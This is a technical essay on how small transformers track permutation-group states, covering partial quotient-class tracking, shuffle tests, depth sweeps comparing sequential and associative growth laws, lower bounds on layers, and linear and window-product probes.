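Some models never track the full state beyond a short stretch, and their errors are regular enough to predict. Zhang and Li trained a four-layer transformer with 3.2 million parameters on A_4, the 12 even permutations of four objects. They drew actions uniformly at random and computed the loss at every position of 100-action sequences. Between positions 17 and 100, the model gave the exact state in 24.98 per cent of cases, compared with 8.33 per cent by chance. The model had therefore learned something other than parity, since every permutation in A_4 is even.

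The four objects form a row A B C D with a left and a right half. A's partner is the object in the same half, which is B at the start. After any even permutation the partner is B, C or D, and each occurs in four of the 12 possible arrangements. The action 2314 turns the row into C A B D, so the partner becomes C. The action 2143 swaps both neighbouring pairs and leaves A's partner unchanged. Applying 2314 and then 2143 gives A C D B, and the reverse order gives D B A C, but A's partner is C in both. Every action moves the partner zero, one or two steps around the cycle B, C, D, so a model can find the partner by adding up the steps modulo 3 and ignoring the order of the actions.

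The transformer had learned this grouping. It chose a state with the correct partner in 99.96 per cent of cases and spread its probability almost evenly over the four candidates. Zhang and Li call such a group of states a quotient class. The classes have to fit together, in the sense that the class of a product depends only on the classes of the permutations in it. For S_3, odd and even states form two such classes of three. If a model always guesses blindly within the class it has chosen, then

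exact accuracy = class accuracy / class size

For A_4 this gives 99.96 / 4 = 24.99 per cent, against the measured 24.98. The formula has no adjustable parameter, and it held across the permutation groups that they tried, with three runs for each:

| Group | States | Class size | Class accuracy, % | Exact accuracy, % | Chance, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 6 | 3 | 99.89–99.92 | 33.29–33.36 | 16.67 |
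| A_4 | 12 | 4 | 99.97 | 25.00–25.01 | 8.33 |
| S_4 | 24 | 12 | 99.77–99.98 | 8.29–8.35 | 4.17 |
| S_5 | 120 | 60 | 79.36–99.99 | 1.31–1.66 | 0.83 |
| A_5 | 60 | 60 | – | 1.65–1.68 | 1.67 |

The A_4 runs in the table trained for twice as long as the others. The weakest S_5 run is a useful test because its class accuracy was only 79.4 per cent. If the model guessed at random among the 60 states in its predicted class, it would identify the full state 1.32 per cent of the time, and the run scored 1.31 per cent. A_5, the even permutations of five objects, has no classes between the single state and the whole group, and the transformers stayed at chance on it.

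The ratio is informative only if class accuracy is high. A model that guessed at random among the 12 states of A_4 would get the class right a third of the time and the exact state a twelfth of the time, which is also a ratio of four to one. Zhang and Li ran a further check that did not assume any particular classes. They grouped states for which a model gave similar outputs, and in 38 of 41 transformers the groups matched the expected classes. In the other three, each group contained a single state, and all three models could track the full state over at least part of the tested range.

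More training did not remove the limit. A transformer trained on S_4 for five million updates was accurate on the exact state for only nine actions, and after that it predicted little more than the parity. One possible reason is that sequences with the same class but different exact answers push the weights in opposing directions. In the A_4 model, the part of the training signal that distinguishes members of a class peaked at position 5 and, after averaging over examples, had dropped to under 2 per cent of that peak by position 40. Zhang and Li changed the training signal in several ways, but the model did not stay accurate for more actions, and they do not settle on a cause.

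These networks have only a fiftieth of the parameters of Pythia-160M, and Li and colleagues' larger models learned the full state up to about their training length. Partial tracking is therefore a common outcome of training, not a fixed limit of transformers.

### Shuffling the actions

If a model only tallies its inputs, changing their order should not change its output. Zhang and Li tested 28 transformers trained on seven groups, using 2,048 sequences for each. At each position, they randomly reordered the actions up to that point and measured the change in the model's output probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Beyond the stretch where a model tracked the exact state, the average divergence was between 0.0012 and 0.0163 bits. Within that stretch, shuffling did change the output, as it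 must for a model that composes permutations in order.

A small divergence makes both sequential and associative composition unlikely at those lengths, since both depend on order, but it does not prove that the model ignores order completely.

Zhang and Li also prove that, for sequences of three or more actions, the counts of each action determine the class of the product and nothing finer. A model that uses only counts can still exceed the accuracy the formula gives on short sequences, because some collections of actions favour particular results. On S_3, the best possible accuracy without using order is about 63 per cent for three actions, 55 per cent for four, 38 per cent for eight and 33.5 per cent for 17. So an accuracy of 50 per cent on four actions, though three times chance, is not evidence that the model composes the actions.

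A model can also track classes of states that depend on the order of the inputs. In one run on S_4 with only odd permutations as inputs, a model tracked six classes of four states each. These classes multiply like the permutations of S_3, so the model must use the order of the inputs to find them. Class accuracy was 89.33 per cent, again about four times the exact accuracy of 22.34 per cent. Shuffling the inputs noticeably changed the output in runs of this type, so a model can pass the shuffling test for composition without tracking the full state. Five of 21 runs with restricted inputs showed classes finer than a tally of the inputs can provide.

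### Accuracy by position

The remedy is to measure, before running any other test, the model's accuracy at every position on the exact state, the parity, and the class for every grouping that the group allows. All three accuracies come from checking whether the model's most probable state is correct, has the right parity and falls in the right class. Parity is the only grouping for S_3 and S_5. S_4 has parity and the six classes of four states, and A_4 has the three classes defined by A's partner.

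| Parity accuracy | Exact accuracy, S_3 | Exact accuracy, S_5 | Likely situation at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100% | About 100% | About 100% | The model has the full state |
| About 100% | About 33% | About 1.7% | It has only the parity |
| About 100% | In between | In between | It solves some sequences, or has partial information about all of them |
| About 50% | About 17% | About 0.8% | It has learned nothing useful at this length |

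A single average over positions hides these differences. A model that tracks S_3 perfectly for 10 actions and only the parity for the next 90 averages 40 per cent, the same as a model that is right 40 per cent of the time at every length. Zhang and Li had a similar problem with the symmetries of a square, where the class size is two and the formula gives 50 per cent. Their three models averaged 55, 53 and 53 per cent over positions 9 to 100, but 50.7, 50.2 and 50.0 per cent over positions 17 to 100, because the first range included positions that the models tracked exactly.

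A drop in accuracy early in the sequence can come from a missing start token rather than a failure to track state. Some transformers encode only the distance between tokens, and without a start token they cannot distinguish one action from the same action repeated, because attention averages identical vectors. The A_4 model dropped to 92.2 per cent at the second position for this reason. Adding a start token gives the model a way to distinguish the two.

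Without checking that the model tracks the full state, an experimenter can misidentify its algorithm. Suppose a model trained on S_3 tracks the full state for the first 30 actions and only the parity after that, and the experimenter applies prefix patching to sequences of 100 actions. When the clean and corrupted sequences differ in parity, the output follows a parity count computed in a few early layers, as expected from the constant-depth algorithm. When they have the same parity, their outputs are nearly identical, so the patch has almost no difference to restore. The model might still compose its first 30 actions associatively, which a test on sequences of that length could show.

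## Measuring how the longest reliable sequence grows with depth

An experimenter can use a model's accuracy at each position to find its reliable length, the longest sequence on which accuracy stays above a stated threshold. One model's reliable length is weak evidence about its algorithm. Comparing models with different numbers of layers is more useful, because each extra layer adds a fixed number of actions to a sequential model's reliable length but multiplies an associative model's.

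### Two growth laws

Suppose each layer of a sequential model applies c updates to the state. The first action needs no layer, so L layers cover

1 + cL actions

An associative model that merges k neighbouring blocks per layer starts with single actions. It has blocks of k actions after one layer and k × k after two, so L layers cover

k^L actions

The ideal rules have c = 1 and k = 2, but a trained network can have other values, and a small sweep may then fail to distinguish the rules. The table compares a sequential model that applies four updates per layer with an associative model that merges pairs.

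| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, 1 + 4L | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 33 |
| Associative, 2^L | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 |

The sequential model handles more actions than the associative model up to four layers, where the two differ by a single action. At eight layers, the associative model handles nearly eight times as many actions as the sequential model. A depth sweep therefore needs depths that differ by a large factor.

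Some layers may not compose anything, for example because the network first has to convert its input into a convenient form. With b such layers, the laws become 1 + c(L - b) and k^(L - b), so the fit has to treat b as a free parameter. Measurements at three equally spaced depths can still distinguish the laws in principle. If models with 6 and 24 layers have reliable lengths of 20 and 320, the linear law predicts the average of those lengths, 170, for a 15-layer model, while the exponential law predicts the square root of their product, 80.

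### Running the sweep

The experimenter trains several models at each depth, with the same width, data and number of updates, and measures accuracy by position on new sequences. The training sequences should be much longer than any of the models can handle, or their length may determine the result. Plotting reliable length against L, first with length on a linear axis and then on a logarithmic one, shows which law fits better. Sequential models should give a straight line when the length axis is linear, and associative models when it is logarithmic.

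Definitions of reliable length differ. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses the last position at which a model is at least 95 per cent accurate. Zhang and Li use the longest stretch from the start over which accuracy stays at or above 75 per cent, and Li and colleagues use the length at which accuracy drops below 98 per cent. These definitions can give very different lengths for the same model. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the early dip in accuracy of Zhang and Li's A_4 model would end the unbroken stretch after one action, but it would not affect the length under Merrill and Sabharwal's definition.

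The threshold also matters if accuracy declines gradually. A model that made one uncorrected error in every thousand updates would have a reliable length of 51 actions at a 95 per cent threshold and 20 at 98 per cent, whatever its depth. If two thresholds give nearly the same length, the model has a sharp limit, which is when the growth laws apply.

Results also vary between training runs. The best run at each depth comes closest to what that depth allows, and the average describes what training usually produces. The best of ten runs tends to beat the best of three, so comparing best runs across depths requires the same number of runs at each depth.

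### What one model can settle

One model is sometimes enough to rule out the simplest sequential algorithm, which applies one update per layer and so covers only 13 actions in twelve layers. If a twelve-layer model tracks 100 actions sequentially with an average of c updates per layer, then 1 + 12c must be at least 100. This makes c at least 8.25, so some layer must apply at least nine updates. When the actions are uniformly random, a model that ignored even one of them would perform at chance, so correct answers at the end of the sequence mean that all 100 actions influenced the output.

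A layer that applied nine updates by looking up the result would need an entry for every combination of a state and nine actions, which is about 60 million entries for S_3 and 6 × 10^20 for S_5. Marchetti and colleagues' construction avoids storing every combination, but their formula still gives about 23 million hidden units for S_3. A twelve-layer model that handles 100 actions on S_5 is therefore not updating a state layer by layer in any practical sense. On S_3, a model with the same result could be either counting or merging, since merging in pairs takes only seven layers.

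If a network succeeds at some length, we can infer a minimum amount of work that each layer does, but we can't infer a maximum from a failure, because training may have missed a solution that the network could represent.

### How many layers are enough

Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can track any system with finitely many states using depth that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, but under conditions that ordinary transformers do not meet. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the construction removes residual connections, relies on special positional encodings and needs different parameters for each input length. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the construction's attention weights must also grow in proportion to n log n, where n is the maximum sequence length.

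Merrill and Sabharwal prove a version that keeps the residual connections and doesn't depend on a particular positional encoding. For n actions it takes

4 × ⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. Each doubling costs several layers because the network has to find the preceding block, fetch its product and delete values that it no longer needs. This version still uses a different network for each length. A single network that repeats the same layers can serve every length, at a cost of 8 × ⌈log2 n⌉ + 9 layers. For 100 actions the two formulas give 33 and 65 layers, compared with seven for the ideal doubling rule. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction states that 32 layers are enough for sequences of 107, but that figure ignores the rounding, and the formula as written gives 64.

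The proof assumes that attention splits its weight evenly among the highest-scoring tokens and that the number of bits of precision grows as log n. It also covers only a final answer at an end marker, while the permutation models must give a state at every position.

### How many layers are necessary

Liu and colleagues' theorem shows that log n layers are sufficient, which doesn't rule out a shallower construction. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) nevertheless cites the theorem as showing that transformers require more depth for longer inputs.

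Merrill and Sabharwal provide evidence that depth must grow with sequence length. They show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and a width that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Such a transformer could handle S_5, or A_5 (the even permutations of five objects), at every length only if TC0 equaled NC1, the class in Barrington's theorem.

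This still does not make log n the minimum number of layers. A layer that merges k blocks of S_5 by looking up the result needs a table with 120^k entries. If k equals log2 n, the table has about n^6.9 entries, which is polynomial, and the number of layers grows only as log n divided by log log n. This reduction is useless in practice, because merging five blocks per layer would cover 100 actions in three layers but require a table of 25 billion entries in each. Mozer and colleagues credit Merrill and Sabharwal with proving that log n layers are both necessary and sufficient, but the theorem establishes only that they are sufficient. They rightly add that the proof concerns which solutions exist, not whether training finds them. Some limits can be proved without relying on unproven conjectures, by measuring how much information the parts of a computation must exchange, but *Pause Tokens*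 notes that these apply mostly to single-layer models.

A direct lower bound comes from Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*. They represent a tracking task as a graph in which each state points to the states that produced it. If the longest chain has n links, a transformer needs at least

⌈log2(n + 1)⌉ attention layers

The proof treats the chain as a linked list, in which each entry contains only the location of the next. In each layer, a position can read the entry it points to. That entry has done the same in earlier layers, so the distance covered roughly doubles with each layer, reaching 2^L - 1 links after L layers.

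The proof assumes that a layer can't connect two states that have no direct link. That is reasonable when the model must read one entry to find out where the next one is, but it is too strong for state tracking in general. If someone flips a light switch 15 times, the light goes through a chain of 15 state changes. The bound requires four layers for this, yet one layer can count the flips and take the remainder modulo 2. Fagnou and colleagues acknowledge that attention might gather the whole sequence and leave the feedforward network to compute the result, but they consider this suboptimal unless the model is far larger than necessary. For parity problems like this one, the required width grows only in proportion to the sequence length. The bound therefore applies to following references and not to composing permutations, where every action's place in the sequence is known in advance.

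### A sweep from six to 24 layers

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of permutations from A_5, with lengths up to 1,024 and a loss at every position. A_5 has no parity, and a model can't learn any part of its state by tallying the inputs. Zhang and Li found that recurrent networks can still learn coarser groupings of its states, such as sets of three. A model that guessed within such a set would be right only about a third of the time, far below the 95 per cent threshold, so partial tracking can't inflate the reliable length. All models were 512 units wide, with 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers, and the analysis used the best of several runs at each depth. The fitted relation between the number of layers d and the reliable length n was

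d = 4.8 log2 n - 15.8

with an r² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Each extra layer lengthens the reliable sequence by about 16 per cent, and doubling it takes about five layers. The table sets the fitted lengths beside three theoretical ones.

| Layers | One update per layer | Merrill and Sabharwal's four-layer construction | Trained models, fitted | Doubling in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
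| 6 | 7 | 1 | 23 | 64 |
| 12 | 13 | 2 | 55 | 4,096 |
| 18 | 19 | 8 | 132 | 262,144 |
| 24 | 25 | 16 | 313 | 16,777,216 |

Merrill and Sabharwal compare the slope of 4.8 layers per doubling with the four layers per doubling of their construction, and conclude that the models learned something that uses a similar number of layers per doubling, perhaps slightly more. But the trained six-layer models handle about 23 actions, while the construction needs nine layers to combine two and, at depths up to 24 layers, handles fewer actions than one update per layer would. The models therefore can't be carrying out that construction step by step.

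Other parallel methods also take more than one layer per doubling. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (Yau, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard one, the Blelloch scan, which merges blocks up a tree and then passes the results back down to fill in the missing prefixes. It needs far fewer multiplications than the associative rule on long sequences, but it takes about twice as many rounds, and so about two layers per doubling. You therefore can't tell from the slope of a depth sweep which parallel method a model uses.

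The shape of the curve helps separate parallel from sequential solutions. If every layer contributed to sequential tracking, a fourfold increase in depth would raise the reliable length less than fourfold, but the fitted increase is more than 13-fold. A sequential model with a few idle layers could match the two end points, but it would handle about 168 actions at 15 layers, whereas the fit gives 85. This roughly twofold gap is larger than the fit's typical error of about two layers, or a factor of 1.3 in length (r² = 0.93 over seven depths), so the exponential law is the better description.

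Merrill and Sabharwal do not report a linear fit, and a high r² alone would not rule out a straight line. A straight line fitted to seven points lying exactly on their curve would still have an r² of about 0.89. The two fits differ clearly only beyond the tested range. At 48 layers, the curve predicts about 10,000 actions and the straight line about 620. The curve also can't hold for very shallow models, since it predicts a reliable length of almost ten for a network with no layers.

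The counting argument supports the same reading. Even the six-layer models would have to apply four updates per layer to reach 23 actions sequentially. For A_5, that means 60^5, or nearly 800 million, combinations of a state and four actions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers* suggests, based on the sweep, that logarithmic depth might be necessary for training on certain systems. This is fair if "necessary" refers to what this training procedure found at one width.

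### More layers or more parameters

A deeper model of the same width also has more parameters, so its longer reach might come from size alone. Merrill and Sabharwal's second sweep separates the two explanations. It kept the depth at six layers and varied the width w from 128 to 1,024, with the result

n = 7.2 log2 w - 41.7

and an r² of 0.98. The fitted lengths are about 9, 16, 23 and 30 actions for widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. Each doubling of the width adds about seven actions.

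Parameter count grows roughly in proportion to depth times the square of width, so a network with 24 layers and width 512 is about as large as one with six layers and width 1,024. The deep network handles about 313 actions and the wide one about 30, so size alone explains little of the effect.

Fagnou and colleagues also make a comparison at equal size, using two tasks. One task uses 128 numbers in 16 blocks of eight. The first block contains random values, and each later block lists the positions of the entries in the block before it, in shuffled order. The model must follow these references back, which takes up to 15 steps from the last block. In the other task, the model reads a description of items being put into boxes, removed and moved, and must give the final contents of every box. The harder version has up to 31 operations and describes moving "the contents" of a box without naming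 the items.

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | References, accuracy (%) | Boxes, standard (%) | Boxes, harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 49.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 6.4 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 90.9 | 65.3 | 84.8 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 98.5 | 83.7 | 94.3 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 100 | 84.6 | 97.0 |

The figures for the boxes are the share of examples in which the model got every box right. Fagnou and colleagues also built an attention layer that adds up paths of all lengths through the chain of references. With this layer, a one-layer model of 3.3 million parameters solved the reference task perfectly, while the standard model of the same size was right about half the time. On the harder boxes, a two-layer model with the new layer scored 99.1 per cent, against 58.8 per cent for an ordinary one. Small models evidently have enough parameters for these tasks, but the standard ones lack a way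 to follow a long chain in few layers.

The table is less informative about the growth law. Fagnou and colleagues read it as confirming their bound, which requires four layers for 15 references and five for 31 operations. But each column averages over short and long chains drawn from one distribution of lengths. In the harder boxes task, roughly half of the examples have five operations or fewer, so a model can score well without handling the longest ones. Accuracy rises smoothly to 97 per cent at five layers, the supposed minimum, and nobody trained a six-layer model for comparison.

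A small sweep also can't separate the two laws on the reference task. A chain of 15 references has 16 entries. The exponential law reaches 8 entries at three layers and 16 at four, while four steps per layer would reach 13 and 17, so both laws put the minimum at four layers. The task itself counts against the sequential explanation, because a model has to read one reference before it knows where to look next, and attention acts only once per layer. A five-layer model that followed one reference per layer would fail on any chain longer than five, but the trained models were always right.

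### When training sets the limit

A short reliable length can mean that the network is too shallow or that it did not learn the solution in training. A transformer with two or three layers can in theory compose permutations from S_3 by counting, but Zhang and Li's four-layer models learned little more than parity beyond the first few actions. In a sweep of models like these, the reliable length would not grow with depth because none of them learned the task.

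Comparing the models already trained at different depths can show where training failed. A deeper network can copy a shallower one by having its extra layers output zero, so the best possible reliable length can't fall as layers are added. If a 12-layer model handles fewer actions than a nine-layer one, training failed at 12 layers. Large differences between runs also suggest a training problem. On the standard boxes task, Fagnou and colleagues' three-layer models averaged 65.3 per cent with a spread of 19.2 points, which is larger than the difference between the three-layer and four-layer averages.

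Too little training data can also limit the length a model handles reliably, in a way that looks like a depth limit. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* reports more than 200,000 training runs that searched for the smallest training set with which a model learns a task. It varied the maximum length from 5 to 30 and the number of states from 2 to 100, and capped each run at 250,000 updates. The amount of data needed grew much faster with both maximum length and number of states for six-layer transformers than for recurrent networks. Transformers learned a single fixed length fairly efficiently, but needed far more data to learn a range of lengths.

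A sweep on too little data could be misleading. The transformers needed two million sequences to learn to output running totals modulo 5, even though one round of counting can solve that task at any length and six layers are plenty. With a tenth of the data the models would have failed, and an experimenter might have blamed their depth.

In a sweep over depth, too little training data would tend to flatten the top of the curve, because deeper models need more data to learn the longer sequences they can reach, and the amount of data stays fixed. An exponential law could then look linear or seem to level off. Retraining the deepest models on half as many sequences would test for this. If their reliable length drops, data were limiting it, and the top of the curve underestimates what the depth allows. This is less of a concern with Merrill and Sabharwal's 100 million sequences than it would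 be with Li and colleagues' 900,000, but Merrill and Sabharwal did not report such a check.

### Cutoffs close to the training length

Li and colleagues call their 98 per cent limit the cutoff length. In their models it was close to the training length of 100 actions, so it reflects that length and is only a minimum for what twelve layers can do. Merrill and Sabharwal's fit gives a shorter length for twelve layers, 55 actions, but their models had a different architecture and width and trained on sequences of up to 1,024, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

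The same network can have quite different cutoffs at different stages of training. Li and colleagues trained five models of the same depth on the first 10 actions, then on 25, 50 and finally 100. After the second stage, all five were perfect on 25 actions, but only those that later became associative generalised to 50. GPT-2's position embeddings can add a further limit. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so training from scratch on 100 positions never adjusts the vectors for later ones.

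These cutoffs can't reveal a growth law, but comparing them is useful. The associative models had the same cutoff for the state and its parity, while the parity-associative models had a longer cutoff for parity. A parity count needs no extra layers as sequences get longer, so this is the pattern to expect if the limits came from the two separate computations. The associative models also tended to generalise better overall.

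A sweep that measures the reliable length for both parity and the full state would be even more informative. In parity-associative models on S_5, the length for parity should barely change with depth, while the length for the full state should grow roughly exponentially. In associative models, the two should grow together. The sweep requires training sequences well beyond 100 actions, since a seven-layer model whose reliable length doubled with every layer would already cover 128, and adding layers could not raise a cutoff near 100.

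### The flat curve for three objects

A model that uses the constant-depth algorithm on S_3 needs only enough layers for two rounds of counting, so its reliable length should jump at two or three layers and then stay flat as depth increases. The length at which it levels off depends on the network's width, the training length and how precisely attention can average over many tokens.

A plateau helps identify the algorithm only if it begins at a depth too small for merging blocks, because associative models trained on 100 actions would also plateau from about seven layers on. To handle 100 actions in three layers, each layer would have to merge blocks five at a time. For S_3 that takes only 7,776 combinations, which a layer could plausibly store. At 1,000 actions, each layer would have to merge ten blocks at a time, with about 60 million combinations, so counting becomes the more likely explanation.

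Running the same sweep on S_5 gives a control, because no constant-depth solution should exist for that group. A flat curve on S_5 would suggest that the training length or the data is imposing a ceiling. If the models use the constant-depth algorithm on S_3, the curve should be flat on S_3 and rise on S_5, given the same training lengths and model sizes for both groups.

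## Reading prefix states layer by layer with linear probes

A linear probe can examine the activations of a single trained model, whereas a depth sweep needs many models and looks only at their answers. The experimenter freezes the model, collects its activations on new sequences, and fits a classifier that predicts the prefix state from one activation vector. For S_3, the probe gives each of the six states a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector plus a constant, and picks the state with the highest score. Pythia-160M has vectors of 768 numbers, so its probe has 4,614 parameters for S_3 and 92,280 for S_5. Repeating the fit after every layer shows how many positions hold their prefix state at each depth, which differs between the candidate algorithms. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the state, but not that the model uses it.

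### Fitting the probes

The probe reads h_(t,l), the residual stream at position t after layer l, but it is easy to pick the wrong vector. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that the usual software for Pythia models records the stream before each layer and again after a final normalisation. A twelve-layer model therefore returns 13 vectors per position. Entries 0 to 11 are h_(t,0) to h_(t,11), but the last is a rescaled version of h_(t,12), so a probe fitted on it isn't comparable with the others. For Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, the same software records the stream after each block, so comparing the two models by index is off by one layer. Under the associative rule, one layer doubles the number of solved positions, so this error would make a model look twice or half as fast as it is.

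The probe's data should come from sequences that the model did not see in training, and each sequence should go entirely into either the probe's training set or its test set. Jiang assigned 80 per cent of the sequences to the probe's training set before pooling their positions. Neighbouring positions in a sequence share nearly all their inputs, so splitting by position would test the probe on near-copies of its training data. On S_3, the two sets will still overlap in the first few positions, because there are so few possible openings.

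Jiang fits one probe per layer and shares it between all positions. Fitting a separate probe at each position requires 100 times as many fits for a sequence of 100 actions, but those probes would also succeed if the model represented the same state differently at different positions. If the separate probes succeed where the shared probe fails, the representation depends on position. The penalty on large weights also needs careful tuning, because too strong a penalty reduced accuracy at one layer from 97.8 to 41.8 per cent in Jiang's hardest case.

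As a check, a probe at the last layer should do about as well as the model, since the model's output is a linear readout of nearly the same vector. Jiang's probe was only 63.0 per cent accurate on S_3 at the last layer of a fine-tuned Pythia-160M, which suggests that the model had not learned the full state at every position. Probing its earlier layers would then reveal little about how a successful model composes.

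### Averages, chance and positions

Suppose that a model tracks 100 actions from S_3, and that the probe does no better than chance, 1/6, at any position without its prefix state. If k positions hold their states, the average accuracy is

(k + (100 - k) / 6) / 100

After layer 5, the sequential rule has solved six positions, so the average is (6 + 15.7) / 100, about 22 per cent. The associative rule has solved 32 positions, which gives 43 per cent. If the model also has the parity at every position, the other 68 positions score 1/3 instead of 1/6, and the average is 55 per cent. The table assumes that the parity-associative model has the parities from layer 2 onwards.

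| Layer | Sequential (%) | Associative (%) | Parity-associative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 20.0 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 38.7 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 43.3 | 54.7 |
| 6 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| 7 | 23.3 | 100 | 100 |

Guessing inflates all of these figures. With a for the measured accuracy and c for the accuracy of guessing, the standard correction is

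(a - c) / (1 - c)

At layer 5, this correction turns 22 and 43 per cent into 6 and 32 per cent, the shares of solved positions. On S_5, the uncorrected averages at layer 5 would be 6.8 and 32.6 per cent, which also correct to 6 and 32, so results for the two groups can be plotted on the same axis.

A corrected average can still mislead if the model has partial answers. Jiang trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 40 actions, each either one particular swap or one particular rotation. The corrected accuracies after layers 1 to 4 were 0.18, 0.29, 0.46 and 0.91, equivalent to about 7, 11, 18 and 37 solved positions. But a probe that could recover only the parity at every position would have a corrected accuracy of 0.20, so the 0.18 after layer 1 could come from about 7 solved positions or from partial answers at all 40.

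On S_5, knowing the parity raises the expected average accuracy at layer 5 only from 32.6 to 33.1 per cent. The probe's log loss, which measures its remaining uncertainty in bits, shows the effect of parity more clearly. The loss for an unresolved state is 2.58 bits on S_3 and 6.91 bits on S_5, and knowing the state's parity reduces it by one bit in both cases. With 68 unresolved positions, the average loss falls by 0.68 bits on either group.

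Average accuracy also doesn't show which positions are solved. After five upward rounds, the tree-shaped Blelloch scan has solved positions 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. That is six positions out of 100, the same number as under the sequential rule, and the two averages agree at every layer up to the sixth. A plot of accuracy by position distinguishes them, because the sequential rule solves positions 0 to 5. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made such plots in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* for transformers that apply one block of layers repeatedly. They found that the solved positions formed an unbroken stretch from the start of the sequence, which grew by a constant number of positions with each repetition.

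A map of 12 layers and 100 positions has 1,200 cells, so some will look interesting by accident. With 1,000 test sequences, an accuracy near the chance level of 1/6 has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so about three cells should differ from chance by more than 3.5 points even if the state can't be decoded in any cell.

Summaries often name the layer at which a state becomes readable, but that layer depends on the definition used. Jiang found that on a bracket-counting task, probe accuracy was exactly 100 per cent at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture, so the "best" layer changed with the random seed. Jiang therefore takes the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses the first layer at which the probe beats a control by 50 points.

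### Probing for window products

The state probe can't show what an unresolved position contains. The position still holds its own action under the sequential rule and the product of a block under the associative rule, but the probe's accuracy is at chance in both cases.

To see why, let W be the product of the last w actions at position t, leaving out at least one earlier action. Then s_t = s_(t-w) W. If the actions are independent and uniformly random, s_(t-w) is also uniformly random, and it is independent of W because the two have no action in common. Multiplying by a fixed permutation v sends the six possible values of s_(t-w) to six different values of s_t, so for every state g

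P(s_t = g | W = v) = P(s_(t-w) = g v^(-1)) = 1/6

In the eight-action example, position 7 holds 231 after layer 2, the product of a_4 to a_7. Then s_7 is 231 if s_3 is 123, 213 if it is 132, 321 if it is 213, 312 if it is 231, 123 if it is 312, and 132 if it is 321. Each state occurs once, so knowing the window does not help determine s_7, even if the window leaves out only a_0. Knowing s_t also gives no information about W.

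A second probe, trained to predict the window product, can therefore distinguish the algorithms. Li and colleagues probed for states and parity but not for window products, and no published study appears to have run this test, so the predictions below are based only on the idealised rules. They give the expected accuracy on S_3 at positions 32 to 99 after layer 5, with a window of 32 actions.

| Algorithm | State probe (%) | Window probe (%) |
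|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 17 | 17 |
| Associative | 17 | 100 |
| Parity-associative | 33 | 50 |
| Constant-depth | 100 | 17 |

The 50 per cent figure assumes that the parity-associative model stores the window's rotation count. That count narrows the window product to two permutations of opposite parity. The model stores the parity of the whole prefix, which doesn't determine which of the two is correct.

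The window probe would also detect the mixed rule, which builds blocks of four actions and then advances the state by one block per layer. If we test a range of window lengths on sequences longer than eight actions, windows of two and four actions should be readable in a mixed model, but never eight, whereas the readable window in an associative model keeps doubling. Readable short windows alone are weak evidence for the associative rule, because a sequential layer that applies two updates at once might also combine the two actions before updating the state. Windows from earlier layers may remain readable in later ones, since each layer adds to the residual stream and need not erase what is there.

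A version of the test that takes less work uses the state probe's mistakes. The experimenter fits the probe only on positions whose states the model has already computed by a given layer, then applies it to later positions at the same layer. If the model stores states and window products in the same format, the probe's predictions at the later positions should match the window products. At position 7 after layer 2, the probe should predict 231, not 312. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, because the model may store states and window products in different formats.

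All of this depends on uniform, independent actions. Suppose the actions are independent but nine in ten do nothing, and a position holds only the product of the last two of five actions. The first three actions all do nothing about 73 per cent of the time, and that product then equals the state. A state probe would be right at least that often, even though the position doesn't hold the prefix state.

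### What a probe can compute by itself

A probe is a small model, and a powerful one can work out an answer that the network has not yet computed. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Composing blocks involves this function because the parity of s_7 is the exclusive-or of the parity p of s_3 and the parity q of the product of a_4 to a_7.

Suppose that an attention head has brought p to position 7 but the network has not yet combined it with q, so the vector holds the two bits in separate directions. A linear probe computes a score up + vq + b and answers "odd" when the score is positive. To be right in all four cases it needs

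- b < 0 and u + v + b < 0, for the two cases in which p and q are equal
- u + b > 0 and v + b > 0, for the two cases in which they differ

Adding the first pair of conditions gives u + v + 2b < 0, and adding the second pair gives u + v + 2b > 0, so no linear probe can satisfy all four conditions. The best linear boundary classifies three of the four cases correctly. Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting a linear probe, does worse. If the four cases are equally common, its best fit sets both weights to zero, and the probe performs at chance.

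A neural probe with two hidden units has no such difficulty. Writing max(0, x) for the output of a unit, the expression

max(0, p + q) - 2 max(0, p + q - 1)

gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases. This probe would report that position 7 knows its parity, although the probe itself did the last step.

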